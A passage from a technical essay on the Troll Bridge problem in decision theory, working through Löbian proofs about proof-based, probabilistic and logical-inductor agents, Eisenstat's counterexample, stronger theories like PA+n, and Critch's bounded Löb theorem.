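The numbered proof above avoids the problem because it discharges both assumptions before it uses Löb's theorem, and it applies the theorem to the whole conditional L. Very little has to change in Demski's version to achieve this. Under the supposition that the agent crosses, his argument shows

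C → (□L → (C → U() = −10)).

The first of the two occurrences of the condition C is redundant. Dropping it leaves □L → L, which PA proves without any assumption.

Armstrong mentioned a valid form of the rule himself but did not apply it. If □ₐB means "PA with A as an additional axiom proves B", then A → B follows from A → (□ₐB → B) by Löb's theorem for the larger theory. Here A is C, "the agent crosses", and B is "the utility is −10". PA with the additional axiom C proves that the utility is −10 exactly when PA proves L, so the premise becomes C → (□L → U() = −10), which lines 1 to 9 establish. The conclusion is L, so the result stands, although the objection was correct about the post's wording.

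### This agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent

L leads to a simple description of the agent. By L, crossing yields −10. By the troll's rule, crossing yields −10 only if PA is inconsistent. So PA proves that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent. The converse is easier. An inconsistent PA proves everything, including "crossing yields +10", so the agent's first test succeeds and it crosses. Together:

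**PA ⊢ C ↔ □⊥.**

The agent therefore stays if PA is consistent. To confirm this from outside PA, suppose the agent crossed. It would have found a proof that crossing yields +10 or 0, and since PA proves L, PA would be inconsistent by lines 4 to 8. So if PA is consistent, the first and third tests fail, and the agent stays and gets 0.

L affects the agent's decision only indirectly, because the agent's code doesn't mention L or test whether crossing yields −10. To cross, the agent needs a proof that crossing yields +10. Since PA proves L, PA can't also prove that crossing yields +10 unless PA is inconsistent.

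The equivalence also shows that the agent can't prove which action it will take. "The agent stays" is equivalent in PA to ¬□⊥, the sentence Con(PA). If PA is consistent, this sentence is true but PA doesn't prove it, so the agent stays but can't prove that it will. If PA is sound, the agent can't prove that it will cross either, because PA would then also prove □⊥, which is false.

The chicken rule keeps PA from proving ¬C. That was enough to protect the agent in the five-and-ten problem, but it isn't enough here, because L is still provable. No model of PA contains a safe crossing. In models where □⊥ is false, the agent stays, and L is true because its first half is false. In models where □⊥ is true, the agent crosses because of a proof of non-standard length, the bridge blows up, and L is true because both halves are true.

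Provability logic gives an independent check of the equivalence. The agent's third test turns out to be redundant. PA proves that crossing never yields 0, so a proof of "crossing yields 0" would lead to a proof of ¬C, and from there to a proof of "crossing yields +10", and the agent would already have crossed at its first test. Since crossing yields +10 exactly when PA is consistent, the agent comes down to one line:

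C ↔ □(C → ¬□⊥)

The agent crosses exactly when PA proves that crossing implies PA's consistency, so C ↔ □(C → ¬□⊥). Substituting □⊥ for C turns the right-hand side into □(□⊥ → ¬□⊥). A sentence that implies its own negation is false, so this is equivalent to □¬□⊥, which says that PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can itself prove, that holds exactly when PA is inconsistent, so □⊥ is a solution. Provability logic guarantees that all solutions of such an equation are equivalent in PA, and therefore C ↔ □⊥.

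### Why the order of the tests matters

Suppose the agent checked staying before crossing at each utility, with nothing else changed. It would first check whether PA proves that staying yields +10. If PA is inconsistent, it proves this, so the agent would stay. The agent therefore crosses only if PA is consistent. PA can prove all of this, so it proves that crossing yields +10.

The agent would then cross unless PA proved that staying yields +10. Since staying yields 0, PA could only prove this by proving that the agent crosses. So the agent crosses exactly when PA does not prove that it crosses. "The agent crosses" is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability, like the sentence Gödel used in 1931, and any such sentence is equivalent in PA to Con(PA). So if PA is consistent, this agent crosses and collects +10.

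Demski came close to this case in a reply to Armstrong, who had proposed an algorithm that left the order of actions open. Demski sketched an argument by cases and concluded that PA would still be inconsistent. But for an agent that tries staying first, the assumptions □L and C give only □□⊥, which means that PA proves its own inconsistency. A consistent theory can do that if it is unsound. The troll blows up the bridge only if □⊥ is true, so L does not follow. Proof-based choice therefore leads to refusal when the agent tries crossing first, but not under every ordering.

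### Eisenstat's version of 2015

Eisenstat published the mathematics four years before Demski's post, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015). The paper refutes a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about which provable conditionals describe what would really happen. It uses two numbered actions, without the story of the troll and the bridge.

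```
U():
    if A() = 1 and PA is consistent:     return 10
    if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent:   return 0
    otherwise:                           return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10":   return 1
    otherwise:                           return 2
```

Action 1 corresponds to crossing and action 2 to staying. The payoffs 10, 0 and 5 are ranked the same way as +10, −10 and 0. The agent searches only once, which Eisenstat justifies by pointing out that action 2 clearly yields 5. If the agent can't prove that action 1 yields 10, it has no reason to look further.

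The counterpart of L is "if A() = 1, then U() = 0". Eisenstat proves it using Gödel's second theorem instead of Löb's. Let X be the negation of this statement, that the agent takes action 1 and its utility is not 0, and let T be PA with X added as an axiom. Inside T, one can argue as follows.

1. PA is consistent. *Otherwise action 1 would have yielded 0, contrary to X.*
2. PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10". *The agent took action 1, so its search succeeded.*
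3. PA proves A() = 1. *PA can verify the proof that the search found, and the agent's code does the rest.*
4. PA does not prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0". *If it did, then by lines 2 and 3 it would prove that the utility is both 10 and 0, and it would be inconsistent.*
5. T is consistent. *The sentence in line 4 is the negation of X. If PA doesn't prove the negation of X, then adding X to PA produces no contradiction.*

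So T proves its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states Gödel's theorem for a wide class of theories whose axioms a machine can list. T belongs to that class, so T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes X, which means PA proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0.

Eisenstat notes that Löb's theorem would work equally well. Lines 1 to 5 show that X implies "PA does not prove ¬X". The contrapositive is "if PA proves ¬X, then ¬X", which is the premise of Löb's theorem for ¬X. His proof also avoids Armstrong's objection, because X is an axiom of the theory whose consistency is in question, so no assumption is still open when he applies Gödel's theorem.

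The result would be uninteresting if PA proved that the agent doesn't take action 1, so Eisenstat also shows that PA does not prove the opposite conditional, "if A() = 1, then U() is not 0". If PA is inconsistent, the agent's search trivially succeeds, and it takes action 1 and gets 0. PA can't rule out this case, so it has a model in which the agent takes action 1 and gets 0, which makes the opposite conditional false in that model. For the same reason, PA proves that taking action 1 implies □⊥ but does not prove that it implies ¬□⊥. If PA is sound, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

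Eisenstat also considers an agent that looks only at proofs up to some length n. An ordinary computer could run this agent, given enough time. The proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n, roughly the number of digits needed to write n. The agent will not find a proof within its limit that action 1 yields 10. If it did, it would take action 1, and PA would prove that the utility is both 10 and 0.

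Because this agent's search ends, PA can confirm that the search fails and prove that the agent takes action 2. This refutes the "if" part of "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", so PA can prove that statement, and likewise for any other amount. Such a proof must be longer than n, so the agent never finds it, whereas the proof that action 1 yields 0 is short.

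## What the proof assumes about the agent's logic

In Troll Bridge, the agent searches for proofs in PA, and the troll checks whether PA is consistent. The set-up doesn't require the agent and the troll to use the same theory, so the simplest change is to give the agent a stronger theory than the one the troll checks.

### A stronger theory for the agent

Let PA+1 be PA with Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, as an additional axiom. The agent runs the same four tests as before, testing crossing first, but now it searches for proofs in PA+1. The troll's program implies that crossing yields +10 if PA is consistent, so PA+1 proves that crossing yields +10. The agent's first test succeeds, it crosses, and since PA is in fact consistent, it gets +10.

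The earlier proof breaks at line 9. Suppose that PA+1 proves L and that the agent crosses. Lines 3 to 8 still lead to a contradiction, but in PA+1 rather than PA. The troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, and PA+1 could be inconsistent even if PA is consistent. This would happen if PA were consistent but proved its own inconsistency. So it doesn't follow that the troll blows up the bridge.

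The extra axiom gives the agent no evidence about whether PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, PA+1 would be inconsistent too and would prove everything, so the agent would still cross, and the bridge would blow up. The agent therefore does exactly as well as one that crosses without reasoning. PA can also prove that this agent crosses, because the proof that the agent finds can be verified in PA.

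The troll can respond by testing PA+1 instead. D1 to D3 and Löb's theorem also hold for PA+1, so the proof still works with PA+1 in place of PA, and the agent refuses again. We can continue the sequence by defining PA+2 as PA+1 with Con(PA+1) added as an axiom, and so on. PA+0 is PA. Suppose the agent searches in PA+n and the troll tests PA+m.

- **If n is greater than m**, the consistency of PA+m is an axiom of PA+n or follows from its axioms. The agent proves that crossing yields +10, and crosses.
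- **If n is at most m**, suppose that PA+n proves L and that the agent crosses. As before, PA+n is then inconsistent. PA+m contains all the axioms of PA+n, so it is inconsistent as well, and the bridge blows up. Löb's theorem for PA+n gives L, and the agent refuses.

The agent crosses exactly when its theory is stronger than the one the troll tests. In Demski's story, the troll punishes faults in the traveller's own logic, so n and m are equal however far up the sequence the agent goes. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so an agent using any of them does not cross.

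### Problems that some theory in the sequence solves

A strong enough agent does as well as possible against a troll that tests one fixed theory, and the same holds for a wide class of decision problems. A problem is *extensional* if the outcome depends only on the agent's action, not on its program or reasoning. It is *provably extensional* if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The optimality theorem for modal UDT states that for every provably extensional problem there is a number n₀ such that the agent gets the best available outcome if it searches for proofs in PA+n, for every n ≥ n₀.

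The theorem covers problems that we can write in provability logic with finitely many actions and outcomes. To see why it holds, we replace the agent with a program that always takes action a. The sentence describing the outcome then contains only ⊥, boxes and ordinary connectives. PA+n proves or refutes any given sentence of this kind once n is large enough. For example, PA+1 proves Con(PA). Because the problem is provably extensional, the agent gets the same outcome from taking a as this program does. So for large enough n, PA+n proves the true utility of every action.

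The agent searches from the highest utility down, so it stops at the best true utility at the latest. A spurious proof cannot make it stop earlier. If one did, the agent would take an action for which PA+n had proved a higher utility. Since PA+n is sound, the agent would then get that utility, but no action yields more than the best true utility.

If the troll tests PA+m for a fixed m, the problem is provably extensional, because the consistency of PA+m doesn't depend on which agent is crossing. In this case n₀ is m + 1. If the troll instead tests whatever theory the agent uses, the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that searches in PA and one that searches in PA+1 may both cross, but the troll tests a different theory for each, and PA can't prove that the two tests give the same result.

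The number n₀ depends on the problem, and no single n is large enough for all of them. For any agent with two possible actions, we can set up a problem that rewards any program that acts differently from that agent and punishes any program that acts the same. Logicians working on modal UDT call this the agent's "evil" problem. It is provably extensional, since what the original agent does is a fixed fact. The original agent always gets punished, while a trivial program that takes the other action gets rewarded. An agent with a strong enough theory can work out which action that is. "Best available" here means best among all programs. The original agent could not have done better by acting differently, because it would still have matched itself and been punished.

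### When the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent

Some problems that are not provably extensional look even easier than Troll Bridge. Suppose an agent always gets 5 for taking action 2. It gets 10 for taking action 1, unless PA proves that it doesn't take action 1, in which case it gets 0. PA is sound, so it never proves this about an agent that does take action 1. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore gets 10, even a program that returns "action 1" without any reasoning.

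Modal UDT, searching in PA and trying action 1 first, takes action 2. Let A₁ stand for "the agent takes action 1", and let M be the sentence A₁ → □¬A₁. By the payoff rule, M amounts to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Inside PA:

1. □M. *Assumption.*
2. A₁. *Assumption.*
3. PA proves that action 1 yields 10, or PA proves that it yields 5. *The agent took action 1, and its search ends no later than the proof that action 2 yields 5.*
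4. □¬A₁. *By line 1, PA also proves that action 1 yields 0. The payoff can't be two different numbers.*
5. A₁ → □¬A₁. *This discharges line 2 and is M.*
6. □M → M. *This discharges line 1, so by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ M.*

According to M, the agent takes action 1 only in models of PA where PA "proves" that it doesn't. In these models, the agent takes action 1 because of the implicit chicken rule, and the payoff rule penalizes taking it for that reason. The chicken rule guarantees that such models exist, but they are poor evidence of what the action would really lead to.

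The agent also can't detect the problem. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and refutes neither action. Action 2 is therefore the best choice according to these conditionals.

The failure does not persist when the agent searches for proofs in a stronger theory, such as PA+1, provided that the payoff rule still refers to proofs in PA. The optimality theorem does not guarantee this, because the payoff rule puts the agent's action inside a box.

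1. Suppose that PA proves ¬A₁.
2. Then PA+1 proves ¬A₁ too, and therefore proves that action 1 yields 10, since anything follows from a refuted "if" part.
3. This is the agent's first test, so the agent takes action 1. PA can check the proofs involved, so PA proves A₁.
4. PA now proves both ¬A₁ and A₁, so it is inconsistent.

PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □¬A₁ → □⊥. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves that PA doesn't prove ¬A₁ and therefore, this time for a good reason, that action 1 yields 10. The agent takes action 1 and gets 10. The same derivation works for every PA+n with n at least 1. If we also change the payoff rule so that it depends on what PA+1 proves, the six-line argument applies to PA+1, and the agent goes back to action 2.

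### An agent that crosses by default

Stuart Armstrong objected that the Troll Bridge argument seems to depend on the last line of the agent's code. If the agent's default is to cross, it could have crossed without proving anything, and line 3 of the proof no longer follows. Demski replies in *Troll Bridge* that it would be worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depended so heavily on its default. He adds that we can change the troll to match the agent, since the general rule is that the troll punishes crossing "for a dumb reason".

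The agent with four tests needs neither reply, because it never reaches its default. Its fourth test checks whether PA proves that staying yields 0. PA does prove this, and by D1 it also proves that this is provable. PA can therefore rule out a crossing by default, whatever the last line is, so line 3 stands with this small addition and the agent refuses to cross, as before.

The default makes no difference for many other agents either. Suppose PA can prove from an agent's code that if the agent crosses even though PA proves L, then PA is inconsistent. Then □L and C together imply □⊥, so the bridge blows up. PA therefore proves that □L implies L, and by Löb's theorem it proves L. The agent then stays, unless PA is inconsistent. Slepnev's three-step agent is an example if its chicken rule checks crossing first. Telling it to cross whenever it finds no provable utility for crossing changes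 nothing, because a proof of L is a proof of a utility for crossing.

The default matters only if the agent can reach it and cross even though PA proves L. We get such an agent by stopping after the first two tests:

```
A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = +10":   return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = +10":    return stay
    return cross
```

This agent stays only if its second test succeeds. Since staying yields 0, PA can prove "staying yields +10" only by proving that the agent crosses. If PA is sound, it can't prove this about an agent that stays, so the agent crosses. It gets +10 against the original troll, and Armstrong's objection is correct in this case.

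Suppose the troll also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by default, meaning that it reaches the last line. Assume that PA proves L and that the agent crosses. If it crossed because of its first test, the earlier reasoning gives □⊥ and the bridge blows up. If it crossed by default, the bridge blows up under the new rule. So PA proves □L → L, and therefore L. Demski is right that the agent can again prove the bridge would blow up.

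But this agent still crosses, because the argument that it crosses didn't depend on the utility of crossing. Its first test can't be what makes it cross, since PA would then prove two utilities for crossing and hence that the agent stays, which is false. The agent therefore crosses by default, and the bridge blows up. The modified troll restores the prediction of disaster, which is now correct, but not the refusal to cross.

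An agent that stays if PA proves L, the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and otherwise crosses will refuse to cross even a bridge with no troll. If PA proves L, the agent stays, which makes L true because its "if" part is false. So PA proves □L → L, and by Löb's theorem it proves L. This is the spurious proof from the five-and-ten problem, and the agent has no chicken rule to prevent it.

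### A limit on the length of proofs

No actual program can search all proofs, so we should check whether the refusal depends on unlimited search. The first difficulty is that Löb's theorem fails if we simply limit the length of the proofs it refers to. PA can confirm by a finite search that ⊥ has no proof of at most a million symbols. It therefore proves "if ⊥ has a proof of at most a million symbols, then ⊥". If the theorem held for a fixed limit, PA would prove ⊥.

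Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that avoids this, for use with programs that cooperate by reading each other's code. It replaces the single sentence φ with a family of sentences p(k), one for each number k. Write □≤n φ for "φ has a proof of at most n symbols". Then, for a suitable function f:

**If PA ⊢ for all k, □≤f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a number k₀ such that PA ⊢ for all k > k₀, p(k).**

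The premise requires one proof that covers every k at once, which excludes the counterexample. If p(k) is ⊥ for every k and f(k) = k, PA would have to prove that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction. That statement is Con(PA), which PA doesn't prove.

The proof system must be able to represent every computable function. Its notation must express the number k in about log k symbols, as binary does, rather than with k successor symbols. It must also allow proofs to introduce abbreviations, so that long expressions don't have to be written out each time.

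The function f must also be computable and grow fast enough. Critch defines a function E such that, if φ has a proof of k symbols, the system can verify this by proving □≤k φ in at most E(k) symbols. The system must also be able to prove that □≤k φ implies □≤E(k) □≤k φ, which is D3 with lengths added. The function f must outgrow E applied to any multiple of log k. If E is linear, f only has to grow faster than log k.

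To apply the theorem to the bridge, let the agent consider only proofs of at most k symbols, and let L(k) be "if this agent crosses, its utility is −10". The troll still tests for contradictions of any length. Suppose that L(k) has a proof within the limit f(k) and that the agent crosses. The agent must have found a proof that crossing yields +10 or 0. Together with L(k), this means PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent's search was finite, so PA can also prove, step by step, that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. The same reasoning works for every k, so by the theorem PA proves L(k) for all sufficiently large k, and the agent still doesn't cross despite its limited search.

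The proof of L(k) is also short compared with k. Eisenstat estimated that its length grows only with the logarithm of k, the agent's limit, and a lemma in Critch's paper explains why. Once PA has a single proof that covers every k, the proof for a particular k needs just a few more lines, in which only the number k itself gets longer as k grows. Doubling the limit therefore adds about one binary digit to the proof.

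Critch thought it reasonable to expect a linear E for practical theorem provers, and a later presentation of the theorem assumed one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) instead prove a bound for a specific system, PA with two extra constants for the actions in a game. They show that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough, even without the abbreviations, and checked the result in the proof assistant Lean. This weaker bound suffices because the Löbian argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is some power of log k, and raising such a length to the sixteenth power still leaves it below k when k is large.

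The threshold for a "large" k may be very high. Even if we ignore all constants and start from a proof of only log k symbols, the sixteenth power of log k stays above k until k reaches about 10³². The degree-16 polynomial is an upper bound, so the actual proofs may be much shorter. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give a practical estimate of it.

Limiting the troll's proof search, unlike limiting the agent's, can lead the agent to cross. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge only if PA has a proof of a contradiction with at most m symbols. PA can confirm by a finite check that there is no such proof. An agent with unlimited search therefore proves that crossing yields +10, and crosses. An agent with a limit of k symbols also crosses if k is large enough for it to find this proof. If the troll searches far enough beyond the agent's limit, the agent again refuses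 to cross, because the contradiction in the Löbian argument also has a bounded length.

The case where the two limits are equal is harder to settle. Duclaux and colleagues report a result by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that a theory needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0, to prove that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has shown whether a proof of about n symbols exists. If one fits within the agent's limit, the agent can use it to cross.

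### Logics without one of the derivability conditions

A logic that lacks one of the derivability conditions might not be subject to Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach's "Löb-safe" logics drop D3, which for belief is called positive introspection and says that if an agent believes something, it believes that it believes it. They keep the counterparts of D1 and D2 for both belief and knowledge, along with the axioms that whatever the agent knows is true and that it never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach also leaves out negative introspection, which says that if an agent doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't, because including it would restore positive introspection.

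He replaces introspection with the weaker requirement that the agent may believe φ only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows φ. A second version of the logic requires only that the agent's *knowledge* not rule this out. Requiring the agent to believe that it knows φ would be too strong, because positive introspection would follow again.

Suppose such an agent meets a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent believes a contradiction. The Löbian argument fails because both line 6 of the proof and Löb's theorem use D3. The agent also has an axiom that it believes no contradiction, so it can derive that crossing yields +10. By the counterpart of D1, it believes this, and it crosses if it acts on its beliefs. Ahrenbach doesn't apply his logics to decisions, and he leaves open even how such agents would play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

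An agent that searches for proofs in PA can't adopt this solution, because D3 is a fact about PA's proofs, not an optional axiom. Switching to Rosser's predicate doesn't help either. The agent would cross if the troll tested for consistency in Rosser's sense, but the switch doesn't affect a troll that tests for ordinary contradictions.

Ahrenbach's axioms for knowledge have another problem, which doesn't involve D3. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent doesn't know D".

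1. Suppose the agent knows D. Whatever it knows is true, so D is true, and the agent doesn't know D.
2. The supposition refutes itself, so the agent doesn't know D.
3. This is equivalent to D, so we have proved D.
4. By the counterpart of D1, the agent knows D, which contradicts line 2.

Ahrenbach intends his logics to allow self-referring sentences, so he can't exclude D. He shows that Löb's theorem is not derivable from his axioms, but they are still subject to the older paradox. His axioms for belief avoid it when used on their own, because they don't include the claim that whatever the agent believes is true. An agent that used only these axioms would cross for much the same reason as the agent with PA+1, since in both cases the consistency that the troll tests for is an axiom. The difference is that without D3, Gödel's second theorem no longer prevents a consistent agent from assuming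 its own consistency.

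## Agents that use probabilities still refuse

An agent that acts only on proofs can't take a calculated risk, and an agent that uses probabilities can. Let p be the chance that the bridge explodes if the agent crosses. The expected utility of crossing is then

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (−10) = 10 − 20p.

Staying yields 0, so crossing is better whenever p is below one half. Hardly anyone would put the chance that PA is inconsistent that high. If the explosion has a utility of only −0.000001, the expected utility of crossing is 10 − 10.000001p, which is positive unless p is above about 0.9999999. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of getting across safely should then cross.

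*Embedded Agency* warns that in the five-and-ten problem, an agent that is only 95% sure of its situation can still have the usual trouble "within that 95%". The spurious proof is about what follows if the agent is in that situation, so doubts about the situation don't affect the proof. At the bridge, though, the agent is unsure about its own reasoning, and one might expect that doubt to help more.

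### A probabilistic agent at the bridge

The agent in *Troll Bridge* has a function P that assigns a probability to each sentence. The agent compares its expected utility given that it crosses with its expected utility given that it stays. This is evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an action by the utility one would expect on learning that it was taken.

```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0:                  return cross
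    if P(stay) = 0:                   return stay
    if E[U | cross] > E[U | stay]:    return cross
    return stay
```

To compute E[U | cross], the agent weights each utility u by P(cross and U = u) divided by P(cross). If P(cross) is 0, the expectation is undefined because computing it requires dividing by zero. The first two tests deal with such cases. They are also a chicken rule, because if the agent is certain it won't cross, it crosses immediately.

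The troll now punishes crossing through the first test:

```
U():
    if A() = cross and P(cross) = 0:    return −10
    if A() = cross and P(cross) > 0:    return +10
    if A() = stay:                      return 0
```

Demski also requires P to *respect logic* by giving probability 0 to whatever PA refutes and 1 to whatever PA proves. At first he applies this to everything PA can prove, an idealisation called logical omniscience. PA must also prove that P respects logic, because the argument is carried out in PA.

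### The proof

As before, C stands for "the agent crosses" and L for C → U() = −10.

1. □L. *Assumption.*
2. C. *Assumption.*
3. P(C and U() = +10) = 0, and P(C and U() = 0) = 0. ***Respecting logic:** by line 1, PA refutes both sentences.*
4. If P(C) > 0, then E[U | C] = −10. *No other utility has any probability left.*
5. If P(stay) > 0, then E[U | stay] = 0. ***Respecting logic:** PA proves from the code of U() that staying yields 0.*
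6. P(C) = 0. *The agent crossed, so its first or third test succeeded. The third would need −10 to be greater than 0.*
7. U() = −10. *The agent crossed through its first test, so the troll blows up the bridge.*
8. C → U() = −10. *This discharges line 2 and is L.*
9. □L → L. *This discharges line 1.*
10. PA ⊢ L. *Löb's theorem.*

This proof is shorter than the one for the proof-based agent because the troll looks directly at P, so line 6 is enough to set it off. The earlier proof had to derive □⊥ to do that.

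Since PA proves L, P gives L probability 1. Suppose that P gives positive probability to everything that PA doesn't refute. If P(C) were 0, PA would refute C, but the agent would cross, so PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, P(C) is positive, and the agent compares −10 for crossing with 0 for staying, and stays. If P could give C probability 0 without PA refuting C, the agent might cross, but then the bridge would explode.

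PA can't rule out that it is inconsistent, and no genuine probability function can respect an inconsistent theory. Demski points out in the comments that if PA is inconsistent, the two requirements of "respecting logic" conflict. Giving 0 to whatever PA refutes would make the probability of every sentence 0, but giving 1 to whatever PA proves would make it 1. The proof works with the first convention, since P(C) is then 0 and line 6 still holds.

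### Why the odds drop out

The only fact the proof uses about the explosion's utility is that −10 is not greater than 0. The same is true of −0.000001, so the agent would stay with that utility too. Because ties go to staying, it would stay even if the explosion had utility 0 and only kept it from getting the 10.

Demski also considers an agent that crosses in a tie. He changes the troll so that it blows up the bridge in a tie as well, and the proof works as before. This change is unnecessary if the explosion is worse than not crossing, because the two expected utilities then differ under the assumption □L.

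The agent's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, makes no difference either. A commenter objected that an agent that is confident, but not certain, of its own consistency would cross, because crossing would have an expected utility above zero. Demski replied that even an uncertain agent gives L probability 1 once it has a proof of L, whatever it believed before.

The agent needn't have serious doubts about itself. L implies that if the agent crosses, then P(C) = 0, since the troll blows up the bridge only in that case. The first test makes the agent cross if P(C) = 0. So PA proves that "the agent crosses" and "P(C) = 0" are equivalent, and an agent that respects logic gives them the same probability. If that probability is one in a billion, the agent is almost certain that the troll's condition doesn't hold. But its third test uses the probability of an explosion *given that it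 crosses*, which is one billionth divided by one billionth, or 1.

The break-even calculation was correct, but its p has to be this conditional probability, which L fixes at 1. If the agent used the overall probability of one in a billion, it would cross, but it would no longer be judging actions as EDT does. Demski considers the refusal an outright mistake here, although he found it understandable in an agent that can't weigh risks.

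### Agents that haven't seen every proof

Demski argues that the agent doesn't need logical omniscience, which is unrealistic. It only has to respect the proofs it has found and eventually find the proof of L. A commenter raised a problem with each of two readings of □. If □ means "provable in PA", then □L doesn't keep a limited agent from crossing, because the agent may not have found the proof. If □ means "the agent's search finds a proof", the ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the search can prove only finitely many statements. Demski agreed that □ needs the second reading and pointed to Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem.

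The argument is then much the same as for the proof-based agent with a limited search. Suppose that L has a proof within the agent's limit and that the agent crosses. The agent has found the proof, so its reason for crossing can't have been that crossing looked better. It must have crossed because P(C) was 0, so the bridge explodes. If the limit is large enough, the bounded theorem again implies that L has a short proof, which the agent finds, and so it stays.

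*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which applies the bounded theorem to programs that read each other's code, explains that the self-referring sentence in the proof lets an agent reason about its own search without endlessly simulating itself. The argument needs the agent's probabilities to be consistent with one another for the handful of sentences in lines 3 to 6. It also needs a thorough search, and Demski concedes that not every bounded search is guaranteed to find the right proof.

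### From the chicken rule to random exploration

The agent's refusal is frustrating because it could apparently just cross and find out that the bridge is safe. Suppose the agent meets the same bridge many times and learns from what happens. Designers often build exploration into learning agents, which means the agents occasionally try actions at random so that they don't reject an option they have never tested.

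The troll's general rule is to punish crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea, and a random crossing fits that description. Demski also argues that exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule, and he connects them through a series of rules for an action a:

- If PA proves that you won't take a, take a.
- If P(a) = 0, take a.
- If P(a) is less than some small number ε, take a.
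- With probability ε, take a at random.

The rule about proof and the rule about P(a) = 0 coincide if P respects logic and gives positive probability to everything that PA doesn't refute. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε extends the rule to unlikely actions, for which conditional expectations exist but are unreliable. *Musings on Exploration*, a post on how agents estimate the value of actions they rarely take, explains that dividing by a small probability magnifies any error. For example, if P(cross) is 0.001 and the agent's estimate of P(cross and explode) is off by 0.0005, its estimate of P(explode | cross) is off by 0.5.

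Random exploration differs from the ε-threshold mainly in using an outside source of randomness. Under the threshold rule, the agent's own probabilities make it unpredictable, because it does something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The two serve similar purposes: the chicken rule guarantees that the agent's beliefs treat every action as possible, so that it can reason sensibly about all of them, and exploration guarantees that it has some experience of each.

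These rules all make the agent willing to defy a prediction of its own behaviour. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a paper on decision problems that could make otherwise capable agents fail, describes a dilemma about whether to allow this. An agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs if it goes along with a proof of what it will do, and to Troll Bridge if it may defy the proof.

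Demski's exploring agent has a small probability of exploring, which means flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the earlier rules, except that it breaks ties at random. His troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Demski assumes these conditions also cover a crossing caused by P(C) = 0, but he doesn't explain why PA would be inconsistent in that case. We can avoid this gap by having the troll blow up the bridge whenever P(C) = 0 causes a crossing, as it did before.

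Suppose that in a single round PA proves L for that round and the agent crosses. Its expected utilities for crossing and staying, where they exist, are −10 and 0, so crossing didn't look better than staying. The agent was therefore exploring or P(C) was 0, and in both cases the bridge explodes. So □L implies L, and L follows by Löb's theorem.

Suppose the agent explores in 2% of rounds, so that it crosses at random in 1%. If it also crosses whenever it isn't exploring, it gets +10 in 98% of rounds and −10 in 1%, an average of 9.7 per round. About 99% of its crossings are safe. Once it accepts L, it crosses only in the 1% of rounds when exploration makes it, and the bridge explodes each time, so its average falls to −0.1. Every crossing it then observes fits L, so exploration gives it no reason to reconsider.

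### An agent built on a logical inductor

Demski calls it "a bit weird" to have an agent update on proofs as ordinary evidence, because this is known to handle logical uncertainty poorly. He therefore turns to *logical inductors*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The algorithm often learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood long before it could check the individual cases.

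The algorithm runs a market. Each sentence has a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's current probability. The traders are simple programs, and a theorem prover publishes new results every day. The prices must prevent any efficiently computable trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. LIDT, the decision theory built on this algorithm, takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the day's prices and occasionally explores.

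According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring LIDT agent that faces one bridge problem after another may cross successfully for a long time, reliably collecting +10 and apparently learning that crossing is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. If this is right, a long record of success protects an agent no better than a favourable prior does. But Demski omits the proof from the 2019 post, remarking that it is a little more complicated than the Bayesian case.

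Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) contains an earlier sketch of the argument. It studies an agent that lets an early stage of the market choose a policy for using later prices. In its version of the problem, staying yields 5, crossing safely yields 10 and an explosion yields 0, so the break-even chance is again one half. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of exploration. Let L(n) be "if the agent crosses on round n, it gets 0", and let f(n) be the early day on which the agent chooses its policy for that round.

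1. Suppose the theorem prover has proved L(n) by day f(n), and that the agent crosses on round n.
2. Either the agent was exploring or its chosen policy told it to cross.
3. If n is sufficiently large, the prices on day f(n) are nearly consistent with what the prover has proved, so the agent won't have chosen a policy that crosses.
4. The agent was therefore exploring, and it gets 0.
5. So for sufficiently large n, if L(n) has a proof by day f(n), then L(n) is true. By Löb's theorem, L(n) holds for sufficiently large n.

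Demski adds that the inductor can tell whether n is large enough by checking how consistent its beliefs are. Choosing the policy earlier only postpones the failure, as long as f(n) keeps growing. He credits the ideas mainly to Eisenstat and warns that he hasn't checked the sketch in detail.

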